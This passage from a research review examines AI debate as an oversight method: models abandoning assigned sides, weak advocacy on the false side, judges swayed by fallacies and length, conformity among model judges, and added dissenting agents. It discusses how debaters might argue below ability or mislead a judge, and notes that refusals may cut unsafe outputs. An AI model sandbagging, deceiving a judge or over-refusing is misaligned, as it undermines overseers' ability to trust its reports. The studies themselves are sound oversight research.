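The published averages imply that Claude wrote all 57 of its critical texts in runs where it had scored the statement as distorted. When it scored a statement 0 and dropped its assigned role, it hedged.

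Dietrich concludes that a model's factual judgment overrides its assigned role, and reports a similar pattern for the critical role. Gemini 2.5 Flash kept that role in all 22 runs when it gave a statement the lowest score, in 78% of runs with a score of −1, and in none of the 56 runs with a score of 0 or more. One statement was that rent control makes housing less affordable for new tenants in the long run, which much of the economic literature supports. Gemini was supposed to criticise this statement but defended it in two of five runs.

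### How much of the result survives

Dietrich's original prompt for the charitable role included a rule that the fact-check always takes precedence, so a model that criticised a refuted statement was following its instructions. Claude kept the role in only 10% of runs under that prompt. The 39% comes from a revised prompt, which told the advocate to look for a valid core even in a statement that the fact-check contradicts. The precedence rule may have remained in the revised prompt, because Dietrich also mentions placing the role instruction before it. The revised prompt still required the advocate to acknowledge verified contradictions in its score.

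The near-perfect relationship between score and role is also limited evidence, because the advocate gave the score. Dietrich told the charitable advocate to score generously when in doubt, so a generous score is part of playing the role. A run in which Claude abandoned the role would tend to produce both a low score and a critical text. The split between 100% and 0% may therefore arise because the score and the text reflect the same judgment. Scores from an independent assessor would show whether the facts predict the failures.

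The scores also account for part of the gap between the models. Claude called half of its statements distorted, while Mistral did so in 22% of runs. If Mistral had given scores in Claude's proportions, with its own success rate at each score unchanged, it would have kept the role about 54% of the time. Nearly half of the 28-point gap therefore comes from Mistral's more generous scoring. Mistral may have scored more generously because it was playing the role better, or because it was less critical of the statements to begin with.

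Mistral also classified its own texts. Dietrich chose it as classifier because it wasn't an advocate in the original system, but that reason no longer applied once it took the charitable role. No people labelled the texts, so a classifier error can't be told apart from an advocate's failure. The experiment by Liu and colleagues gives some reason to doubt a model's labels. GPT-5.4 agreed with the majority of human readers on an argument's stance 47% of the time, while individual readers agreed with that majority 74% of the time. But many of GPT-5.4's errors were about how strong a stance was, so a classifier with three broad categories may do better.

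Dietrich never ran the advocates without a fact-check, so we can't separate the effect of the supplied facts from the effect of the models' existing views. Claude kept its assigned role in only 18% of runs on the ideologically charged statements, compared with about half on the other two groups. Many of the charged statements, such as one calling foreign aid cuts "prudent and fair", are partly about values, so political leanings or safety training could explain the low rate as well as the facts could.

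The closest thing to a direct test was replacing Gemini with Perplexity's system as the fact-checker. On a set of German statements, Perplexity's system found 2.5 contradictions per statement, compared with Gemini's 1.3, and Claude's fidelity fell from 48% to 33%. On the English statements, the same change raised Claude's fidelity slightly, from 39% to 45%, and made no reliable difference to Mistral's.

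The study is a single-author preprint, and its figures don't always agree. One table counts 71 of Claude's runs as distorted and another counts 75, but only 75 is consistent with the overall rate of 39%. Dietrich's significance tests treat all 150 runs as independent, although the five runs on each statement usually had the same outcome, so the evidence is closer to 30 observations than to 150.

Some findings don't depend on these details. Mistral kept the role 15 to 36 points more often than Claude in both languages and with both fact-checkers, although another classifier would have to confirm this. How often the models kept the role varied widely between statements, so an average rate is a poor guide to how a model will handle a particular question. With the same role and instructions, the models tended to leave the role when their own judgment of the statement differed from the one the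 role required. The partisans in Taubenfeld and colleagues' study drifted in much the same way.

The result doesn't carry over directly to an assigned-side debate, because Dietrich's advocates were assessing a statement and were told to be honest about its faults. A debater's only task is to make the best case for its side, and the judge knows that it is doing this.

### Whether safety training makes models poor villains

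If safety training weakens advocacy, it should also make models worse at playing characters who lie and manipulate. In *Too Good to be Bad*, Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested 18 versions of leading models on 800 fictional characters. They divided the characters equally into moral paragons such as Jean Valjean, flawed but good people, egoists, and villains such as Joffrey Baratheon. The prompt described the model as an expert actor and gave the character's traits and a scene to continue.

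Another model listed the inconsistencies in each performance and deducted between 1 and 5 points for each. The final score was

S = 5 − 0.5D − 0.1Dₘ + 0.15T,

where D is the sum of the deductions, Dₘ is the largest single deduction, and T is the number of turns the character spoke. Average scores were 3.21 for paragons, 3.14 for flawed but good characters, 2.71 for egoists and 2.62 for villains. Most of the fall came between the second and third groups, so the models had trouble with ordinary selfishness and did only slightly worse with malice.

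The models seldom failed by refusing. In one scene, a scheming queen tries to charm her way into a suspicious king's tower. Claude Opus 4.1 had the two characters shout insults and threats at each other, while GLM-4.6, the highest-scoring model for villains, wrote a guarded exchange of hints and provocations. Claude's characters were hostile enough but lacked the cunning that defined them. A debater could fail similarly by asserting its side forcefully while leaving out the misleading argument that would have persuaded a judge.

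Yi and colleagues attribute the decline to safety training, and the ranking offers some support. Claude Opus 4.1 ranked sixteenth of the 18 models at playing villains, although it was near the top of a popular ranking of chatbots. But the two models below it were DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-Max, which Yi and colleagues don't single out as strongly safety-trained. They also never compared a model with a version of itself that lacked safety training.

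The results for individual traits are also mixed. Villains described as deceitful or hypocritical averaged penalties of about 3.5, as the explanation predicts. But manipulative villains averaged less, at 3.39, while loyal villains averaged 3.74 and even loyal paragons averaged 3.43. Loyalty doesn't conflict with safety training, so some characters must be hard to play for other reasons. The scoring formula also makes the results less certain, because four extra turns of dialogue are worth 0.6 points, roughly the gap between paragons and villains. People did not check the ratings, and the rating model may have rated villains less reliably.

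### What developers' rules allow

Developers' published rules don't treat arguing an assigned side as dishonest. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, applies its honesty rules to sincere assertions, which are statements Claude presents as its own view, so arguing a side or writing persuasively at a user's request doesn't count as lying. Under the constitution, Claude should also be willing to make the strongest case for positions it doesn't hold. Under the February 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, models should not lie by default, but users and developers can override that default with explicit instructions. Both companies have separate rules on harm, and a model may still decline to argue a side because of them.

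Under these rules, honesty gives a model no reason to refuse a request to argue for abandoning marriage. Kenton and colleagues suggest that training for honesty hampers debaters, and they could still be right, since a model may learn a broader habit than its developer intended. Dietrich's charitable advocate is a harder case because it had to assess a statement for a system that would use the assessment, and a model could reasonably treat that assessment as a sincere assertion. An experimenter who wants to measure how willing a model is to argue a side should make clear in the prompt that the task is advocacy and that the judge knows this.

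## How well models argue for positions they reject, and the effect on the judge

A model that never leaves its assigned side may still argue it badly. It can pass over its best evidence or answer only its opponent's weakest points, and neither lowers its role fidelity. An experimenter testing whether debate works therefore has to know how well the debater on the wrong side argued, which can't be determined from the judge's accuracy.

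### Truth's advantage and the opponent's effort

When one debater defends the correct answer and the other a wrong one, the judge's accuracy is also the correct side's win rate. In the early experiments, the correct side won well over half the time, including 84% of the time in Michael and colleagues' debates between people. Khan and colleagues had language models debate questions about stories that the judge could not read. The correct side won 76% of the time with model judges and 88% with human ones. Without a debate, model judges answered 48% of the questions correctly and human judges 60%.

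Khan and colleagues also made their debaters more persuasive by having each one write several versions of an argument and keep the one that another model rated most convincing. Judges became more accurate as the debaters became more persuasive. Kenton and colleagues likewise found that stronger debaters helped the judge, though the effect was smaller. Michael and colleagues compared human debaters with a less skilled model. Judges were more accurate with the humans in debates but less accurate with them in consultancies, where a skilled consultant arguing for the wrong answer had no opponent to correct them.

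These win rates have two possible explanations. True answers may be easier to defend, as Irving and colleagues claimed. Or the debater on the wrong side may have argued below its ability, perhaps because its training for honesty got in the way. A simple logistic model illustrates the difficulty:

P(judge chooses the true answer) = 1 / (1 + e^−(t + a − b))

Here t is the advantage of defending the truth, and a and b are the efforts of the debaters on the true and false sides. "Effort" means how much of its ability a debater brings to the case. In an invented example, if t is 0.4 and both sides make the same effort, the judge is right 60% of the time. If the false side's effort is 0.6 lower than the true side's, the judge is right 73% of the time. But the judge would also be right 73% of the time if t were 1.0 and both sides made the same effort. Accuracy depends only on t + a − b, so an experimenter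 who observes 73% accuracy can't tell these two cases apart.

The two cases have different consequences for oversight. In the first, debate would lose most of its value against a model that was actually trying to deceive the judge, because such a model would argue the false side as well as it could. In the second, the judge's accuracy would not change. Weak advocacy can also hurt the true side. If the debater defending the truth is the one whose effort is 0.6 lower, the judge is right only 45% of the time, which is worse than guessing.

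The early results give some reason to think that the correct side has an advantage even when debaters don't hold back on the wrong side. Michael and colleagues' debaters were people, who have not been through RLHF, and the correct side still won most of the debates. If Khan and colleagues' debaters had been holding back only on the wrong side, selecting more persuasive arguments should have narrowed the gap between the sides and lowered the judge's accuracy, but accuracy rose. This isn't conclusive, because the selection was limited to arguments the debater was willing to write, and it may have helped the correct side more.

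In both studies, the debaters could read a text that was hidden from the judge. The wrong side had to explain away passages that its opponent could quote, which may give the correct side a larger advantage than it has in other settings. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) note in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that debate's advantage over consultancy shrinks when the judge can see the text too.

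Letting one debater choose its side, as in Kenton and colleagues' open debates, partly separates the effect of truth from the effect of effort. If two copies of a model believe the same thing, the opponent always argues against its own belief. The opponent's side is false when the first debater chooses correctly and true when it chooses wrongly. In the logistic model, the judge would be right 73% of the time in the first case and 45% in the second. The exponents for the two cases are 1.0 and −0.2. Their average is the truth advantage of 0.4, and half their difference is the effort gap of 0.6.

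Real data would be harder to interpret, because the questions a model gets wrong are often ones where the right answer is hard to defend. Kenton and colleagues compared debate with consultancy, where the model argues unopposed. They reported that when the model chose its side, judges accepted a wrong answer less often if an opponent argued against it.

### Beliefs on questions without a correct answer

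Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, pointed out that the earlier experiments recorded which answer was correct but not which one the debaters believed. A debater that believes a false answer isn't lying when it defends that answer, and it may argue as well as an opponent defending the truth. The researchers therefore chose questions with no agreed answer and measured the debaters' beliefs instead.

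Of the 300 initial questions, 250 were moral scenarios and 50 were matters of opinion, such as whether artificial general intelligence threatens humanity. In one scenario, a teacher sees a student cheating in an exam and must decide whether to ignore it. The student has had a hard time and needs to pass.

Four models answered the questions and later served as debaters: o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Each model was told to take a clear stance in at most 50 words, and answered every question five times. Carro and colleagues treated its most common answer as its prior belief. They then reworded the questions and dropped every one that any model answered inconsistently, which left 145. Each model's answers to repeated questions hardly varied, with an average entropy between 0.01 and 0.02 on a scale from 0 to about 1.10.

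Before some debates, the experimenters described a judge whose character conflicted with a model's belief and asked the model to choose a side. A model that put duty before retribution, for example, would face a vindictive judge who approved of vigilante justice. All four models often chose the side the judge would favour, but they rarely chose to argue against their own view when the prompt didn't describe the judge. A model's choice of side is therefore poor evidence of its belief if the model has been told what the judge is like.

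In the debates, each side wrote three arguments of about 200 words. Debaters were told that winning was the primary objective and that they could not concede. Every pair of models debated every question twice, swapping positions the second time. The judge was Claude 3.5 Haiku, a weaker model, which was given no character to play and was told to be objective. In the simultaneous format, where neither side sees the other's current argument before writing its own, Haiku judged each debate twice with the arguments in a different order, for a total of 24 verdicts per question.

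Carro and colleagues summarised the results as Elo ratings, a system from chess in which the difference between two ratings gives the chance of winning:

P(debater 1 wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁)/400))

A debater rated 100 points above its opponent should win about 64% of the time. In the simultaneous debates, o3 had a rating of 111, Claude 13, GPT-4o −35 and Gemini −88. The experimenters also rated each model separately for debates in which it defended its belief and debates in which it argued against that belief. All four models did better when defending their beliefs, but the size of the gap wasn't related to a model's overall strength. In the sequential format, where the second debater reads the first one's argument before replying, the gap was small for o3, the strongest debater, and for Gemini, one of the two weakest. Claude was nearly as persuasive as o3 when defending its beliefs,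 and fell behind because of the debates in which it argued against them.

A second test produced evidence against weak advocacy, although the previous result appears to support it. The experimenters gave GPT-5-chat pairs of arguments by the same model on the same question, one for the model's belief and one against it, without revealing which was which. GPT-5-chat more often chose the argument against the model's belief as clearer, more relevant and better supported with evidence. When asked which argument was less attacking, it chose the one against the model's belief 46.4% of the time, so models were slightly more combative when they argued for something they rejected.

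Carro and colleagues call this a paradox. They suggest that lying takes people more mental effort and often leads them to tell longer, more elaborate stories, which a reader may take for higher quality, but they doubt that this applies to language models. A simpler possibility is that the defender of an unpopular position has to give reasons, while the defender of an obvious one can rely on the judge's agreement. The better-argued case could then lose because the judge already held the other view.

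### Whether the judge already agreed

Haiku's consistency as the judge gives some support to this explanation. Across the 24 verdicts on a question, it chose the same position 84.5% of the time on average. If it had chosen at random, the more frequent position would have received about 58% of the verdicts. Each model defended each position equally often against each opponent, so differences in the models' overall skill can't explain why one position kept winning. Carro and colleagues conclude that the judge's prior beliefs played a substantial part.

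Shared beliefs could produce the whole advantage even if debaters argued equally well for either position. Suppose two debaters hold the same belief, and it matches the position Haiku usually chooses on 80% of the questions. With Haiku's consistency of 84.5%, the side arguing for that belief would win about 71% of the debates (0.8 × 0.845 + 0.2 × 0.155). Such agreement is likely because the 145 remaining questions were those on which all four debaters had stable views, and many, such as whether a judge should accept a bribe, had an answer that few people would dispute.

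However, high consistency doesn't prove that Haiku held these beliefs beforehand. A position may also win repeatedly because there are better arguments for it, or because all four debaters reject the alternative and argue weakly for it. To tell these three explanations apart, the experimenters would need Haiku's answers without a debate, which they did not collect.

The consultancies are more informative because the judge hears only one side. Each model argued once for each position, which made eight verdicts per question, and Haiku chose the same position in 77.7% of them. If consultants always won when they argued for the position Haiku usually chose, then Haiku must have rejected the consultants for the other position a little over half the time, although no opponent had pointed out a flaw. Haiku also asked the consultants questions, so it may have rejected them because of its own beliefs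 or because they answered poorly.

GPT-5-chat's ratings count against the idea that the debaters' arguments for positions they rejected were weaker. If GPT-5-chat also shared the debaters' beliefs, it should have favoured the arguments for those beliefs, yet it preferred the arguments against them. But clarity and relevance aren't the same as persuasiveness. A clear argument with many examples can still leave out the consideration that would have changed the judge's mind.

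The description of the judge may also have affected the results. The published prompts told debaters to convince a judge whose assigned character leaned towards the position the model rejected, but the real judge had no such character. A case for vigilante justice written to please a vindictive reader may have put off a neutral one. This would make arguments against the debaters' beliefs less successful even if the debaters tried equally hard.

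A better test would find a question on which two models disagree and have both defend the same position. If o3 believes that the teacher should report the student and Gemini doesn't, each could argue for reporting against the same opponent. The judge's preference for reporting would then affect both equally, and any difference beyond the models' usual difference in skill would be due to belief. Without such a comparison, the study doesn't establish that models argue less well for positions they reject. Dietrich's advocates often left their assigned role when they disagreed with it, but no rule barred them from conceding.

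### Keeping the two sides apart

Carro's group returned to factual questions in a larger study, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026). They wrote 100 pairs of statements about ten scientific and technological developments. Each pair belonged to a broader pair of claims about the development. For supersonic aircraft, the broad true claim was that people have built aircraft that can fly at or above the speed of sound, and the broad false claim was that nobody has done so reliably. The specific true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, which constrained an existing market. The specific false statement was that the country funded exploratory research and later gave it up as unworkable.

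Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated each pair, and each copy made three arguments of at most 100 words. Carro and colleagues required each debater to argue in line with the broad claim behind its statement (the *argumentation requirement*). They worried that models trained to be truthful would otherwise exploit ambiguous wording to converge on the same position and argue it in different words.

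Without the requirement, a debater assigned the false statement in the supersonic example could talk only about government research and its disappointing results. Its opponent could accept all of that and still maintain that supersonic airliners were flying. The judge would read two compatible accounts and have little disagreement to settle. Under the requirement, the first debater has to maintain that nobody has built a reliable supersonic aircraft, which its opponent must deny.

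Besides making the dispute clearer, the requirement commits the false side to a larger falsehood than the statement it was assigned, and a sweeping falsehood may be easier to refute. In the logistic model, the requirement may therefore raise t as well as b. The study didn't include debates without the requirement, so its effect on the arguments or the judges is unknown. The requirement is a precaution against convergence, but the study doesn't report how often convergence would have occurred without it.

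The human judges were not experts in the topics. Each one chose between the two specific statements, read a debate and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, which was statistically significant. Accuracy among people who questioned a single consultant instead went from 51.3% to 48.8%. Another group read the debate and then answered a question about a different aspect of the topic. They were right 58.4% of the time. This suggests that people may have revised their view of the whole topic, but the result was not clearly better than chance.

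The experimenters selected participants so that about half began with the false broad belief, but the debate group happened to start below the 50% expected from guessing. The percentages fit a group of 92 people, of whom 38 were right before the debate and 53 (57.6%) afterwards, which is not clearly better than guessing in a group that small. Debate corrected more people than it misled, but many still chose the false statement after reading both cases. Khan and colleagues' human judges were right 88% of the time, in debates where the debaters could quote from a text the judges couldn't see.

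Combining several people's judgments helped more. When the experimenters pooled small groups' answers in a confidence-weighted vote, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Discussing the debate with one another added nothing to what people had gained from reading it.

### Model judges of the same debates

The same debates had mixed effects on model judges. In one condition, the judges answered from what they already knew. In another, the system prompt told judges to hold the true broad belief half the time and the false one the other half, so accuracy began near 50%.

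| Judge | No belief supplied: before debate | After | Belief supplied: before debate | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | 51.5% | 52.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | 52.5% | 53.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | 50.3% | 60.1% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% | 53.8% | 60.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% | 52.3% | 50.8% |

Only three of these ten changes were statistically significant: the rise for GPT-5.2 without a supplied belief, and the rises for Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o with a supplied belief. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it gives the judge information the judge lacks. Models that already knew most of the answers had little to learn. Models with a supplied belief made errors because the prompt told them to answer from the assigned point of view, though it also told them to revise that view if the debate gave strong enough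 reasons. A judge that kept its false belief may therefore only have been following the first instruction. With a supplied false belief, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 3.5% to 20.2%, while GPT-5.2's fell from 16.7% to 5.6%.

Small models did worse as judges. Gemma-3-4B, when not supplied with a belief, was right 72.3% of the time before the debates and 47.5% afterwards. This is some evidence that Claude Opus 4.5 argued the false sides well, since a weak case should not have outweighed what the judge already knew. But accuracy would also have fallen this way if the small model could not follow the debates and chose almost at random.

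The judges could also conform to one another, which can cause errors even when the debaters oppose each other properly. In another part of the study, three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 read a debate, gave their verdicts and then discussed them. During the discussion, 25.1% of the judges in the minority changed their answer, compared with 8.2% of those in the majority. When the prompt required a consensus, the figures were 53.8% and 5.1%. Minority judges gave up a correct answer 25.8% of the time and corrected a wrong one 17.7% of the time. In panels that mixed different models, these figures were 18.7% and 25.8%, but with only three judges the reversal could be due to chance.

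### A critic that may agree

An assigned opponent always disagrees, so the judge can learn whether an answer is right only from its arguments. Elasky and colleagues studied a different design, in which no model has to defend a position it rejects. A *proposer* solves a problem and argues for its solution. A *critic* decides whether it agrees, then argues for that verdict. A weaker model judges whether the solution is correct. In the comparison condition, the proposer still argues for its own solution, but without a critic.

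The problems were programming tasks and visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning. A program could check every solution, but the judge had to decide without that check. The judge saw the whole problem, unlike the judges in Khan and colleagues' study.

Elasky and colleagues scored judges by macro-F1, the average of two F1 scores, one for "correct" verdicts and one for "incorrect" verdicts. Each F1 score is 2PR/(P + R), where P is the share of those verdicts that are right and R is the share of solutions deserving that verdict that receive it. A judge that approves every solution scores badly, even if most of the solutions are correct.

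| Task | Proposer and critic | Judge | Change with a critic, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | +15.7 |

With a simpler prompt, the gain for the first pair was 7.3 points. In the three pairs that improved, the critic helped mostly by stopping the judge from approving wrong solutions. It gave the judge something concrete to check, such as an input on which the program would fail. The share of wrong solutions that the judge approved fell by 7 to 10 points, while the share of correct solutions it rejected barely rose.

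Unlike the rest, these pairs had a critic that could tell correct solutions from incorrect ones better than the judge could from the solution alone, and a judge that treated the critic's statements as claims to verify. In the two pairs without a gain, the critic was about as good as the judge, and the judge checked much less once a critic had spoken, summarising the critic's disagreement as if it were testimony. Such a judge risks something close to peer sycophancy.

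A gap in ability between the debaters and the judge was not enough on its own, since the stronger model solved more problems than its judge in all five pairs. Elasky and colleagues call their two conditions a hypothesis because five pairs can't establish a rule and the conditions always held or failed together.

Rebuttals made no measurable difference, as judges did about as well when they saw only the solution and the critic's opening statement. In this design, the benefit came from a second, independent assessment of the answer rather than from an exchange of arguments. The result therefore has limited implications for assigned-side debate, where the opponent's position is fixed in advance and the judge depends on the exchange to learn which side's claims withstand rebuttal. Elasky and colleagues did not train their models to debate, so rebuttals might matter more for trained debaters,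 such as those in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*.

If the critic is allowed to agree, it no longer has to argue against its beliefs, but the risk of too much agreement returns. A critic that shares the proposer's mistake will endorse it, and the judge will read two stronger models defending the same wrong answer.

### Debates held to the same standard

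Experimenters can deal with unequal effort by discarding debates in which either side argues badly. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) did this in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*. They wrote debates about four detective stories, in which one side accused the culprit and the other an innocent suspect. A language model graded each side out of five on clarity, organisation, evidence, argumentation, responsiveness and conduct. The experimenters regenerated any debate in which either side scored below 27 out of 30.

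The side accusing the real culprit had little advantage in these debates. Six language models judged the four unmanipulated debates and named the culprit in 13 of 24 verdicts (54%). Human judges, most of whom read manipulated versions, were right 63% of the time in the two stories where that side spoke first and 41% in the two where it spoke second, or about half the time overall. By contrast, people who had read the full stories on the website that published them cast between 53% and 86% of their guilty votes for the culprit, counting only votes for the same two suspects.

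The experimenters equalised more than effort, so their result does not show that truth loses its advantage once both sides argue equally well. A fixed plan gave each side the same number of reasons to accuse its own suspect and to clear the other, and specified the purpose of every sentence. If the story contained more evidence against the culprit, the side accusing the culprit could not use the extra evidence. In the logistic model, such a plan reduces t along with the difference between a and b. Four stories are also too few to measure truth's advantage in general.

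The 27-point threshold is also a weak guarantee of good argument. It mostly ensures that the speeches are polished, because a side could lose three of its five points for argumentation and still qualify if its other marks were perfect. Some debates passed the threshold even though the experimenters had instructed one side to commit fallacies, such as misrepresenting the opponent's claim or treating two options as the only ones.

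The study mainly tested whether rhetorical tricks sway human judges. The tricks were fallacies, repeated appeals to an opening fact, unnecessary jargon and greater length. Liu and colleagues applied them sometimes to the true side and sometimes to the false one. Among 369 participants, the tricks shifted verdicts towards the side that used them by an average of 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The estimates for individual tricks ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, and none was statistically significant. Liu and colleagues kept a manipulation only if it moved at least one of six model judges in the intended direction and none the other way, so the average covers only manipulations that had already swayed a model judge.

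Greater length had the largest estimated effect, but the longer speeches also included another reason with supporting facts, so a judge who gave those speeches more weight may have been responding to the added evidence.

The effect of speaking order can't be separated from the effect of the story, because the debater accusing the culprit spoke first in the same two stories throughout. The gap between 63% and 41% may mean that judges favour the first speaker, or only that two of the stories were harder. In the sequential debates in Carro and colleagues' 2025 study, where each pair swapped both sides and speaking order, Haiku favoured the second speaker in five of the six pairings.

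Opponents in the manipulated debates also never pointed out the tricks, as a debate opponent is supposed to. The experimenters rewrote only the speeches of the side that used the trick, so if that side misrepresented its opponent's claim, the opponent's reply, written earlier, did not mention it. The 8.6 points therefore measure the effect of a trick that nobody exposes. The 88 participants who correctly identified the manipulated side chose it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the other participants, so an opponent who pointed out the trick might have reduced its effect.

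## Prompting models to disagree

Experimenters who want stronger opposition can start by asking for it in the prompt, which is easy to change even for models that only their developer can retrain. Several indirect requests have done little to improve accuracy. Offering a payoff for correct answers didn't reduce harmful answer changes in Wynn and colleagues' debates, Hao and colleagues' demand for a concrete reason blocked helpful changes along with harmful ones, and neither making responses anonymous nor adjusting agreeableness improved accuracy much. When models were assigned sides, Dietrich's revised prompt raised Claude's role fidelity only to 39%, and Carro and colleagues did not test the effect of their argumentation requirement. Other researchers have asked for disagreement directly by specifying how much they want, forbidding concession, or assigning one agent to dissent.

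### Setting a level of disagreement

In *Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate*, Liang, He and colleagues (2023) had one copy of GPT-3.5 answer a question and told a second copy that it disagreed with the answer. A third copy acted as judge and could end the debate after any round. They chose tasks in which the obvious answer is wrong. One Chinese sentence, for example, describes an army with a verb that literally means "eat up", and GPT-3.5 translated it as "Eat up an enemy division." The opponent objected that the verb means "eliminate" in a military context, and the judge eventually agreed. On 200 arithmetic puzzles with a tempting wrong answer, GPT-3.5 was right 26.0% of the time alone, 27.5% after reconsidering alone, and 37.0% with debate.

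They then tried four versions of the instruction that both debaters received. The mildest required full consensus on every point, and the strongest required disagreement on every point. The default said that the debaters need not fully agree, because the aim was to find the correct answer. The remaining version called for disagreement on most points, with some consensus on minor ones. Liang and colleagues ranked it below the default even though it calls for more disagreement, so the four levels aren't strictly ordered by how much disagreement they call for.

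Translations of ambiguous words were better when the prompt encouraged some disagreement. The strongest instruction made the debaters disagree 98.8% of the time but did not produce the best translations. Liang and colleagues suspect that constant disagreement turns the debate into a contest, though they did not test this.

A simpler explanation is that a debater who must dispute everything must also dispute correct answers. Smit, Grinsztajn and colleagues (2023) observed this problem in *Should we be going MAD?*, where they ran the same design on seven sets of questions, also with GPT-3.5. On average, the debates ended with worse answers than the first debater gave at the start.

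To reduce the loss in accuracy, they told the opponent what percentage of the time to agree with the other agent, and tried values from 0 to 100. On 376 medical licensing questions, the best setting improved accuracy by about 15% in Liang and colleagues' design and by about 5% in Du and colleagues' design. A third design's accuracy hardly changed. With agreement set to 90%, Liang and colleagues' design went from last to first among seven methods on MedQA, a larger set of medical licensing questions. The 376 questions used to choose the setting came from MedQA, so the design's score there may be somewhat too high.

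On the arithmetic puzzles the pattern reversed, and more disagreement helped. Suppose the first answer is correct with probability p, and that opposition corrects a wrong answer with probability c and spoils a correct one with probability s. Opposition then changes accuracy by

(1 − p)·c − p·s.

If opposition corrects 30% of wrong first answers and spoils 20% of right ones, it raises accuracy by 17 percentage points when the first answer is right 26% of the time, as on Liang and colleagues' puzzles. It makes no difference when the first answer is right 60% of the time, and lowers accuracy by 10 points at 80%. These correction and spoiling rates are hypothetical, but they illustrate why the same instruction can help on trick questions and do harm on questions the model usually answers correctly.

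The number of answer options also matters. Smit and colleagues gave only two for each puzzle, so an opponent who disputed the wrong answer had to defend the right one. With four options, an opponent can replace one wrong answer with another. Their version also had only 50 puzzles, too few to establish the best level of disagreement.

### Assigning one agent to dissent

Some researchers add an agent to object, rather than changing the debaters' instructions. In *RedDebate* (Asad, Obadinma and colleagues, 2025), models debate how to respond to harmful requests. In one version, a "Devil" agent rejects each response even if it is safe, an "Angel" agent supports it, and the original debater then reconsiders. In another, a "Socratic" agent asks the debaters for evidence and clarification.

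On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, debate reduced unsafe responses by up to 17.7%, and by more than 23.5% when the agents also stored lessons from earlier debates. These are the best results for the whole framework, so they don't isolate the Devil's contribution. The Devil rejects safe and unsafe responses alike, so a rejection doesn't show whether a response is safe. Any benefit must come from the reasons the Devil gives or from the debater reconsidering its response. A debater could also give fewer unsafe responses by refusing more requests, which would be a fault if the requests were ordinary.

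Wang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Silence is Not Consensus*, found that teams of agents answering medical questions often settled on an answer without discussing it ("silent agreement"). To counter this, they designed a "catfish agent", a dissenter that adapts to the discussion. It is named after the practice of putting a catfish into a tank of sardines to keep them moving.

A moderator first rates how difficult the case is. In a basic case, the catfish only reviews the moderator's diagnosis. In an intermediate case, it joins a panel of specialists and looks for overlooked diagnoses and weak reasoning. In an advanced case, it moves between teams and chooses its own medical persona. The catfish objects more forcefully when the others agree quickly and uncritically. A panel that has reached agreement stops once two challenges in a row produce no meaningful divergence.

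On difficult MedQA questions, silent agreement fell to 17%, compared with 61% and 64% in two existing systems. Part of this drop comes from the design, which requires team members in advanced cases to respond to the catfish's challenges. The evidence that silence causes errors is weak. In one existing system, silent agreement preceded 61.9% of wrong answers and 64.0% of all answers, so answers reached this way were wrong slightly less often than the others. In the other system, silent agreement was somewhat more common among wrong answers (68.1%) than among all answers (61.0%).

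The gain in accuracy is better evidence. Across nine sets of medical questions, the system scored an average of 12.73 percentage points higher than DeepSeek-R1, the best earlier model in the comparison. Its agents ran on OpenAI's o3-mini, which alone averaged about 28% on these questions. When a model is wrong this often, a dissenter has more wrong answers to correct than right ones to spoil. Some of the gain over a single model may also come from using more agents and rounds.

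A dissenter can do great harm to a group that is usually right. In *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, Li, Naito and Shirado (2025) gave every agent in a group the same facts, which favoured a wrong option, and gave each agent a further fact that the others lacked. In one task, the agents choose where to evacuate. They all know that the hotels across the bridge are ready, but only one agent knows that the river has almost reached the bridge, and only one other agent knows that a dam upstream is about to release water.

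Groups of GPT-4.1 agents chose correctly 23.3% of the time after discussion, while groups of Gemini-2.5-Flash agents did so 88.9% of the time. Telling one agent to dissent raised GPT-4.1's accuracy to 49.2% and lowered Gemini's to 30.6%, so the effect on one model did not predict the effect on the other.

In *CONSENSAGENT*, Pitre, Ramakrishnan and Wang (2025) rewrite the agents' prompts based on how the agents interact, instead of assigning a permanent dissenter. They found that sycophancy makes debates use more computation, because agents that reinforce one another's responses need extra rounds to reach consensus. Their method was more accurate than single models and other debate methods on six sets of reasoning questions. The method aims for a quicker and better consensus, so its higher accuracy doesn't show that the agents oppose each other more strongly. Clearer prompts could also account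 for part of the gain.

### Resistance at the cost of receptivity

Telling a model to stand firm can make it keep its wrong answers as well as its correct ones. Hussain and Nielbo (2026), in *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*, measured both effects in 23 open models with 14 to 70 billion parameters. They used questions from MMLU, GPQA (graduate-level science) and SimpleQA (short factual questions with no answer options).

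Each model first answered every question alone. To measure resistance, Hussain and Nielbo took the questions a model got right and told it in a new prompt that four other AI assistants had all given the same wrong answer. To measure receptivity, they took the questions it got wrong and told it that all four had given the correct answer. The table shows how often models switched from a correct answer to the peers' wrong one, depending on how the peers behaved.

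| What the peers did | MMLU | GPQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| One peer, wrong | 11.2% | 36.5% | 42.5% |
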